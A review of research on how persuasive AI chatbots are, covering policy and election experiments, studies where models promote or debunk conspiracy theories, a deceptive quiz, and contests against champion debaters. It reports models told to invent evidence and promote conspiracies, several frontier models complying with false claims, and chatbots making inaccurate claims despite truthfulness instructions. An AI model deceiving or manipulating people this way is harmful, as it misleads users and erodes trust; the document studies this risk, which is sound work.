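The evidence suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict larger shifts once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model told to supply fact after fact runs out of solid ones and continues with doubtful ones.

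The fabrication test is weak, however, because telling the model to invent things raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The two groups of participants therefore saw nearly the same amount of misinformation. A model that lied far more often, or about one decisive fact, might get different results.

### The largest effect

Finally, the team estimated what a campaigner could achieve by using all the levers together. They forecast how persuasive each combination would be with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, using data that excluded the conversations being forecast. Simply picking the combination with the best result would have exaggerated its power, because the best result among many is usually partly luck. They then measured how persuasive the 500 conversations with the highest forecasts had actually been.

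The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points. Among participants who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2 in the average condition. Opponents have more room to move on the scale, which explains some of the difference. On average, a person who began at 30 would end slightly on the side of support.

The chatbots made about 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition (16% of 5.6).

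This 15.9-point effect is the largest per conversation in the study. It reflects the best combination of models, instructions and training methods available by May 2025, so it does not establish an upper limit. The researchers cite psychological theories that there are hard limits to how far people can be persuaded, but the data do not show where such a limit would lie. They also doubt that many people would hold long, fact-heavy political conversations without payment.

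The participants again came from Prolific, but weighting their answers to match the British census by age, sex and education did not substantively change the main results.

### Presidential and parliamentary elections

The team excluded topics that referred directly to individual people from its list of British issues, so the results provide little evidence about opinions of politicians, whom voters may judge by party and personality as much as by policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which Nature published the same month, reports three preregistered experiments on persuasion about election candidates. They involved 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before the 2025 Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the 2025 Polish presidential election. Each participant was randomly assigned to talk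 to a chatbot that advocated for one of the two leading candidates.

In a US experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The conversation took about six minutes (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*). Chatbots arguing for Trump also moved Harris voters towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who had opposed their candidate by about 10 points. About 1 person in 25 in the United States and 1 in 10 in the other two countries said they would now vote differently. People stated these intentions right after the conversation, and the researchers did not observe how anyone voted.

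One explanation for the gap between countries is that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less well. They describe the mechanism as roughly Bayesian, meaning that people combine new evidence with what they already believe. In a simple version,

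shift = n ÷ (k + n) × (view the new facts support − current view)

where k is the number of facts a voter already has in mind and n is the number of new ones. Suppose a chatbot presents five new facts that support a view 30 points away from the voter's own. A voter with 10 facts in mind moves 10 points (5/15 of 30), while a voter with 30 in mind moves about 4 (5/35 of 30). These numbers are chosen to resemble the results, so they illustrate the explanation without testing it.

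Some other evidence fits the idea that people are easier to persuade about unfamiliar subjects. Lin and colleagues found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, which most voters have heard few arguments about. Kalla and Broockman had found that campaign contact persuades voters in ballot measures and primaries but not in general elections. However, the three countries also differ in party loyalty, media, and how bitter their campaigns were, which could also explain the different effects. A cleaner test would compare famous and obscure candidates within the same electorate.

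As in the British experiments, the chatbots persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence, but some of their claims were false. In all three countries, models that advocated for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims. In an accompanying commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that these inaccuracies appeared even though the models were explicitly told to remain truthful. They attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". Even if chatbots on both sides were equally persuasive, they might therefore misinform one side's voters more than the other's.

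### Newer models against campaign videos

An effect of four points is several times that of the television advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested in 2016. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (March 2026), Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le object that such comparisons mix different participants, questions and years, so they tested chatbots and a campaign video in the same experiment.

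In August 2025, 12,988 Americans took part in the first study, which concerned whether illegal immigrants should qualify for reduced tuition at state colleges. Participants watched an unrelated video, watched a human advocate spend 30 to 60 seconds arguing for the policy, or chatted with an AI model that argued for it. The study measured the share of people who supported the policy, so an effect of 20 percentage points means 20 more supporters in every 100 people. Such an effect cannot be compared directly with a shift on a 0–100 scale.

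On immigration, the human video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. On a second issue, a higher minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank screen. Chen, Kalla and Le instead used the result of an earlier experiment, reweighted to match the new participants. This gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots, but only the immigration comparison comes from a single experiment.

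The chatbots' lead also reflects the amount of argument people saw. In a median conversation, the participant received 614 words over seven turns, far more than an advocate can fit into a minute of video. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are more skilled at rhetoric, though a campaign deciding how to spend its money may not care why they persuade more, provided it can get people to start chatting.

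A second study, in November 2025, tested newer models on 6,157 people. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's initial opinion. Averaged over both issues and both directions of argument, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 (15.6), Google's Gemini 3 (14.7) and xAI's Grok 4 (11.8). Claude had also come first in August. These averages are too imprecise to rank neighbouring models, but the gap between the top and the bottom is better established. On the minimum wage, Claude moved 16.7 people in 100 and Grok 10.7, a difference of about three standard errors.

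Chen, Kalla and Le did not reproduce the British finding about facts. They compared the exact instruction that had worked best in the British research with a plain request to persuade, and it made no difference in either study when averaged over all models. But the models differed widely, as shown here in percentage points for the second study.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
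|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

With the plain instruction, GPT-5 was as persuasive as Claude at its best, but when told to use facts it was the least persuasive of the four models. A model's rank therefore depends partly on how well it responds to the particular instruction. A safety test that tries only one instruction could seriously underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

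To explain the pattern, the three researchers had one AI model identify ten persuasive strategies in samples of conversations and another rate 4,790 conversations on those strategies. Opinions moved most in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call a state representative or sign a petition. GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. Shifts were smaller in conversations where the chatbot rebutted the person's arguments, and no different where it cited sources and numbers. These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way. A chatbot may propose a phone call because the person has already been persuaded, and argue harder because the person is resisting.

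Chen, Kalla and Le also examine why their result conflicts with the two 2025 studies. They tested different models, and Lin and colleagues measured the value of facts by forbidding chatbots to use them, which may make a chatbot worse at conversation generally. Two heavily debated American issues are also a much narrower test than 707 British ones, and participants may have already heard most of the relevant facts about the minimum wage. The British result remains the better estimate for an average issue and for models up to early 2025, but using more facts does not always make chatbots more persuasive.

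### Whether it helps to know that the partner is an AI

Regulators often propose that chatbots should identify themselves, partly to make people more guarded. The experiments above give little support for that effect. The consent form in the British study stated that participants might talk to an AI model. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, and their opinions still moved. Neither design had a comparison group that believed it was talking to a person, so disclosure may have reduced the effects without removing them.

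Some experiments test whether people's beliefs about their conversation partner affect how easily they are persuaded. Rand, Pennycook and Costello, in *Human-AI dialogue research*, list one in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants perceived the AI as human, so trust in machines as neutral experts cannot fully explain the effect. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model always wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position, but participants were easier to persuade when they believed their partner was a chatbot than when they believed it was another participant.

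Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinion more. Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, attributes this to a belief that AI is hard to persuade. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said this was because it has no real opinions or its position is fixed in advance. This belief makes arguing with AI seem pointless, and people who don't argue back put less effort into defending their own view.

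The finding about exercise times may not apply to politics, where people may argue for the sake of their own convictions whether or not they can persuade their partner. Voters might lose this reluctance to argue if a chatbot attacked their party. Still, the finding undercuts the assumption that a label can only make people more cautious.

A label reading "you are talking to an AI" also doesn't tell readers that someone has instructed the AI to change their minds, or on whose behalf, which may be what matters most. The closest evidence on warnings that disclose this comes from written advertisements, where Carrella and colleagues found that telling readers about the targeting did not remove its advantage. None of these experiments measures whether a label leads people to decline the conversation, which is the most obvious way it could protect them. The participants had already agreed to take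 part, and most stayed to the end.

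## Experiments on factual and conspiracy beliefs

Experiments on questions of fact can test whether a chatbot is better at persuading people of the truth than of a falsehood. Researchers can instruct the same model to argue for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others, then compare how far each group's beliefs move. Experiments on policy cannot test this, because nobody can mark an opinion about, say, the minimum wage as correct.

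Either result would be plausible. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and strong arguments tend to persuade people more than weak ones. But a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and a listener can rarely check it during a conversation.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. They suspected that earlier attempts to change such beliefs had been too generic, because two people may believe the same theory for different reasons and a standard leaflet may address neither. Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs instead by a need for control or certainty, which would make evidence nearly useless against them.

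Each participant described a conspiracy theory in their own words, along with the evidence that had convinced them. The model condensed the theory into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded people who rated it below 50, because they did not count as believers. The model then received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, with an instruction to argue against the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. The control group talked to the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether dogs are better than cats.

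In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The reduction was roughly a fifth of the starting belief and was still present two months later. In the first experiment, 27% of the treated believers dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

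These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published article and the analysis code applied different screening criteria, and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The point estimates may shift a little, but the main finding looks secure.

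The result does not seem to depend on one particular script. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. A chatbot also reduced belief in conspiracy theories too new to have decades of published rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, soon after each event, when even investigators knew little. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the chatbot questioned people's reasoning and admitted where the evidence was too thin for a conclusion.

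A few participants in the 2024 experiments named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA project that tested LSD on unwitting people. The chatbot did not reduce belief in these, so it may be harder to talk people out of true beliefs. But these were only 1.2% of cases, and the 95% interval for the change in belief runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

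In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. Uncertain people can be persuaded either way, and using them avoids comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other respects. Software then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

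There was no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who talked to a model about something else.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for it and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them.

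Debunking produced large shifts in belief more often than promotion did, a difference the averages don't show. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Debunking led a minority to more or less abandon the theory, while promotion made a larger number take it somewhat more seriously. On average, people who heard the case for a theory ended at about 69 out of 100, which is closer to suspicion than to conviction. Some ended much higher. One participant in the second experiment went from 49% to 99% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour after talking to GPT-4o.

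### Safeguards and corrections

The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The safeguards made no detectable difference. The model tried to promote the conspiracy in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points, while debunking lowered it by 12.9.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues also instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion raised belief by 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. They did not preregister this experiment and describe its results as exploratory, but the drop in promotion's effect is large.

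The drop had two sources. In 15% of the conversations in which the model had to promote a theory truthfully, it did not try, and often ended up arguing the other side as it went through the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, promotion kept 64% of the effect it had in the second experiment, or about 7.6 points. Together these give

0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

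which is close to the measured 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the model's failure to comply. On this arithmetic, however, the weaker effect of the truthful arguments accounts for slightly more than half.

A model could mislead people using only true statements. It might, for example, correctly describe MK Ultra and leave the listener to infer that the government must be doing something similar today. That conclusion would be false, but a safeguard that checks claims one at a time would miss it because each statement is true. This selective use of facts is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation.

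The fourth experiment tested four leading models of early 2026, which had their standard safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were instructed to promote a theory.

| Model | Tried to promote it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
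| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 was told to argue for the conspiracy but mostly argued against it, so people came to believe it less. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such requests, though the other three models show that developers do not always do so. When told to debunk the conspiracy, those three lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

Among the three models that complied, a larger share of false claims was not associated with more persuasion. Claude had the smallest share and the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the British fabrication test, and these models made false claims far more often than the model in that test.

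All participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy then read a notice that the AI might have used false information and had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had been 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a second, fact-checking conversation, which did not reduce the effect of the debunking.

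So a thorough correction can undo the harm, at least when it follows immediately. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The correcting model had access to the full transcript and the original instructions to mislead, and participants had to acknowledge that they had probably seen false claims. When a chatbot misleads someone at home, they get no such notice and may never find out.

### A quiz with bonuses on both sides

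The conspiracy experiments did not compare the AI with human persuaders. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-choice questions and earned a bonus for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others could chat about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human participants. The human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

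For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to promote either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice "may or may not be helpful". The questions covered general knowledge and short-term forecasts. Some paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or the non-existent *The Ballet of the Swan*.

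People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people working alone.

| Persuader | Promoting the right answer | Promoting the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 | −17.5 |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude promoted it, compared with 59.9% when a human promoted it. The gap was about 3 percentage points when the promoted answer was right and 10 points when it was wrong.

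The figures for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, come from a follow-up experiment with some different questions and its own group of people who took the quiz alone. On the questions both experiments shared, DeepSeek beat the earlier human persuaders only at promoting wrong answers, and its overall advantage was not statistically significant. AI's lead over people therefore depended on the model, although both models were good at misleading people.

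Even with bonuses, the human persuaders were not strong competition. They wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. Claude also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and Liu and colleagues estimate that this explains a small part of its advantage.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek also became less persuasive during the quiz, while the humans did not. The decline was clear only when the models were promoting wrong answers. After quiz takers confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed its later advice 61% of the time instead of 73%.

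People who spotted a wrong answer may have resisted Claude's later advice because they had learned to distrust Claude, or because they knew more to begin with and would have resisted anyway. The first explanation is more likely, because the same analysis found no such drop in persuasion with human persuaders. The human persuaders may have been too brief and tentative for a single error to reduce their influence much.

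### Whether truth helps the persuader

In the quiz, both models seem to have been better at misleading people than at informing them, partly because people had more right answers to begin with than wrong ones. People working alone got about 70 answers in 100 right, so a truthful persuader could correct at most 30, while a deceptive one could turn up to 70 wrong. Claude corrected 12 of the 30 (41%) and turned 15 of the 70 wrong (22%).

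This way of counting has the opposite bias, because people knew some of those 70 answers for certain. In a preregistered check, Liu and colleagues left out 12 questions that almost everyone had answered correctly on their own. Without those questions, Claude's truthful advice raised accuracy by 15.3 points and its deceptive advice lowered it by 10.9. Which effect is larger therefore depends on how easy the questions are, so the quiz cannot show that truth or falsehood has a general advantage.

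The conspiracy experiments are better suited to this comparison because their participants started near the middle of the scale. These experiments found no consistent advantage for truth in the average effect of one conversation, as long as the model was free to lie. An AI system can therefore persuade people of a claim even if it is false, at least when they start out unsure. None of the experiments tried to convince people of a conspiracy theory they firmly rejected.

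Truth did have an advantage when accuracy could make a difference. The case for a false theory became much weaker when the model had to stick to facts, and its effect disappeared when someone checked the claims. In the quiz, deceptive advice also lost influence as people saw more of it. A single private conversation with a model that is free to lie has none of these protections. People who rely on the same chatbot for months have more chances to catch it lying, but a chatbot that is nearly always right could also gain their trust and then use it for one important lie. Ten quiz questions with a random mix of good and bad advice cannot test that strategy.

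### Beliefs that cost little to change

Liu and colleagues accept the objection that people lose little by changing their minds about a quiz question on Edvard Munch. A quiz taker who gave in risked a small bonus, but no friendships, reputation or sense of identity. Anonymous conversations about conspiracy theories have a similar weakness, since participants could revise their rating without telling anyone who shared the belief.

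The 2024 experiments partly answer the objection, because participants chose theories that they believed and rated how important these were to their view of the world. Personal importance made people harder to persuade, though probably not immune. Among people who gave the highest rating, the effect was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, which has obvious ties to party loyalty, fell by 10.6 points. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report reductions for another set of beliefs deeply rooted in group identity in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

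All of these results concern persuasion towards the truth. The best evidence on falsehoods that carry some personal risk comes from the fourth experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. Participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Publishing a post puts a person's reputation at some risk, unlike rating a belief on a slider.

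After debunking, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would share a supportive post rose by about 9 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero, although both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points on the scale. People seem to want more certainty to repeat a doubtful claim in public than to entertain it privately.

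The posts were hypothetical, so they posed no real risk to anyone's reputation. The result may also depend more on whether a claim is respectable than on whether it is true. Most conspiracy theories are embarrassing to endorse in public, and someone who argues against them risks little. People might be less reluctant to endorse a false claim that sounded respectable, such as an invented statistic about the economy.

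## Contests between AI systems and human persuaders

The human persuaders in the quiz experiment typed about 14 words per question for a small bonus, so Claude's win over them is weak evidence of how AI compares with people who argue well and prepare. Other researchers have set language models against stronger opponents, from volunteers in a structured debate to world champions. These contests provide evidence on the ceiling in its relative sense, which is whether AI persuades better than the best humans. The most recent ones also provide some evidence of why AI wins and how much larger its effect could become.

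### Short debates with GPT-4

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran 600 online debates with 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024. Software paired each participant with GPT-4 or another participant and randomly assigned the two debaters opposite sides of one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Debaters had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they learned which side they had to defend, and again after the debate. Movement towards the opponent's side counted as persuasion.

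In half of the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 had instructions to use these facts to make its arguments more persuasive. Participants' odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent were 81% higher (95% interval 26% to 161%) when they faced GPT-4 with these facts than when they faced a human without them. Salvi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, a figure that excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive.

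The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 40% of the people who debated a human end up rating their opponent's side at 4 or 5. Their odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.21 for the people who debated GPT-4 with personal data, which corresponds to 54.7% of them. Now pick one person at random from each group. In 32.8% of such pairs, only the person who debated GPT-4 is at 4 or 5. In 18.1% only the other person is, and the remaining 49.1% are ties. Without the ties, GPT-4 comes out ahead in

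32.8 ÷ (32.8 + 18.1) ≈ 64.4%

of pairs. The 40% is an invented starting point, but any other gives the same answer, because the calculation reduces to 1.812 ÷ 2.812. So the figure does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of its opponents. In this example, it beats the human in only a third of all pairs.

In a simpler analysis, which Salvi and colleagues consider less suitable for a five-step scale, GPT-4's lead over human opponents was 0.36 points, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of this lead reflects how badly the human debaters did. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data, participants tended to move towards the side they had to defend rather than their opponent's. Arguing for a position may harden people's belief in it, which would make a debate a difficult setting for any persuader.

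Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was 22%, with an interval from −16% to 77%, so it could easily be zero. Human opponents did no better with personal data than without it. Salvi and colleagues first concluded that GPT-4 gained from the data, but a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in their direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data. The corrected difference is 49%, with an interval from −3% to 128%, and the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.07.

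Each condition had only 150 debates, too few to detect a modest lead reliably, which may be why the advantage was clear only with personal data. Salvi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that GPT-4 used the data to choose which issues to raise, since its writing style hardly differed between the two conditions. However, a large benefit from personalization would be surprising, because it added only 0.4 points in the much larger British conversation experiments.

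The experiment also leaves open whether strong opinions protect people from persuasion. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, lists the future of the penny among the topics with the weakest opinions and race in college admissions among those with the strongest. On the topics with the strongest opinions, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was 64% and no longer significant. The interval ran from −15% to 216%, so the effect on these topics could be absent or larger than average.

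About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI. Those who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, as in Tomaino's studies, although here being persuaded may have led them to believe their opponent was an AI. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved became more critical of its arguments, but the models still swayed both the people they debated and the audience.

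### Winning over judges

In Oxford-style debates, two sides argue for and against a motion and the listeners decide who won. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, staged 100 six-turn debates of this kind between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama won 51.2% of the verdicts and came sixth out of 21 on average score. Even if all 500 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be over 4 percentage points, so the model was about level with its opponents.

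Raters scored the model higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and convincingness.

A side can win such a debate without changing anyone's mind. The debaters argue assigned sides and don't try to convert each other, and a rater can give the win to a side they still think is wrong. Raters' own views did tend to shift towards the side they picked, whether a human or the model had argued it. Good debating may have persuaded them, or they may have given the win to whichever side they had come to agree with.

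Judges may also reward qualities that do little to change opinions. In the online essay *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, a debater and judge recalls an earlier match in which a human opponent "ran circles around the AI" with fewer facts, because he framed them better and structured his case more clearly. People who rate their own views after a conversation about policy seem to respond more to the amount of information. A model could therefore tie with expert debaters in front of judges and still change more minds.

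### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran contests between AI systems and human persuaders from October 2025 to May 2026 at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their first three studies used the standard design to test persuasion on ten British policies. The AI persuaders were leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

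The researchers tested AI against increasingly strong human persuaders, starting with 132 ordinary people from Prolific. To find out whether some amateurs are unusually talented at persuasion, as "superforecasters" are in prediction tournaments, they also held a four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 people tried to persuade strangers in 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI, and 87 took part.

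The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They voted to argue the policy positions on which they expected to be most persuasive, and every other group then argued the same positions. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

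| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Effects and leads are in points on the 0–100 scale. The smallest lead, over the debaters, has an interval from 3.1 to 6.1. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging about £8 per conversation, which increased with their effect relative to AI's. Lack of effort is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result.

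Skill mattered, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as random laypeople did. The canvassers' long experience helped less here, perhaps because they had gained it in a different kind of conversation. But in a fourth study, AI also beat canvassers from the same firm at raising real donations.

AI also won over nearly half of the people who began opposed to a policy, a larger share than any human group did.

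Group averages could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two studies. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters returned for a second round. The highest was 9.9 points, below AI's average of 13.9 in those studies.

These estimates come from a model that pulls each person's result towards the average of their group. This correction is sensible because a random layperson held only about eight conversations and could easily have met a few persuadable people by luck. But it also makes exceptional individuals harder to find. When the researchers removed it, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If every persuader had been exactly as good as AI, about 16 would have passed that test by chance.

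The researchers estimate that a new persuader drawn from any of the groups would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating AI. This figure assumes that ability follows a bell curve within each group, so it is less reliable for very rare talents. It also doesn't cover untested groups, such as politicians, negotiators and experienced salespeople.

### Coaching the debaters

People in other fields have improved by studying machines that beat them, as strong board game players have with superhuman programs. In the second study, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

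After the coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points in the first study to 4.1 in the second. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with AI's average across all three studies.) About half of this narrowing came from the debaters' gain of 1.0 point, and the rest from a slightly weaker result for AI. The debaters had only eight hours to change a style of argument they had practised for almost nine years on average, so the result is weak evidence of what a year of such training could do.

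Human persuaders were no more persuasive in conversations where they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These made up 71% of the human conversations, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

### Which listeners gave AI the largest lead

AI was ahead of the human persuaders on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of 49 subgroups of the people being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues examined 14 characteristics, and only two clearly changed the size of the lead.

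AI's lead over human persuaders varied with the persuadee's starting attitude. It was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial support for the position and 3.7 points among people at the 75th. The scale probably accounts for part of this difference, because people who start near the top have little room to move. The pattern still matters in practice because persuaders usually want to win over opponents.

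The other was knowledge of the issue. AI led by 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and by 5.4 points among those at the 75th. This fits the simple Bayesian account of the election experiments, in which each new fact counts for less when a person already has many in mind. But the difference is small, so being fairly well informed did little to reduce AI's advantage. The experiment can't show whether the lead keeps shrinking among policy specialists, who typically know far more than a volunteer at the 75th percentile.

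### Slowing AI to human speed

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words and answered in less than a second. The researchers added a constrained AI to the second study to find out how much of AI's lead depended on these differences. They delayed each of its replies by about 92 seconds and instructed it to write messages about as long as the debaters'.

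Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. If E is the average length they want, M the average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already complete, then the new target is

target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

If the desired average is 51 words but messages in the first 40% of conversations averaged 60, the target for the rest becomes (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In practice, the average was 55.

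The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one and tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). An AI system therefore seems to persuade no better than an expert who writes as much in the same time. This also fits the debates with GPT-4, which was told to write only one or two sentences per stage and had no clear lead over humans unless it received personal data.

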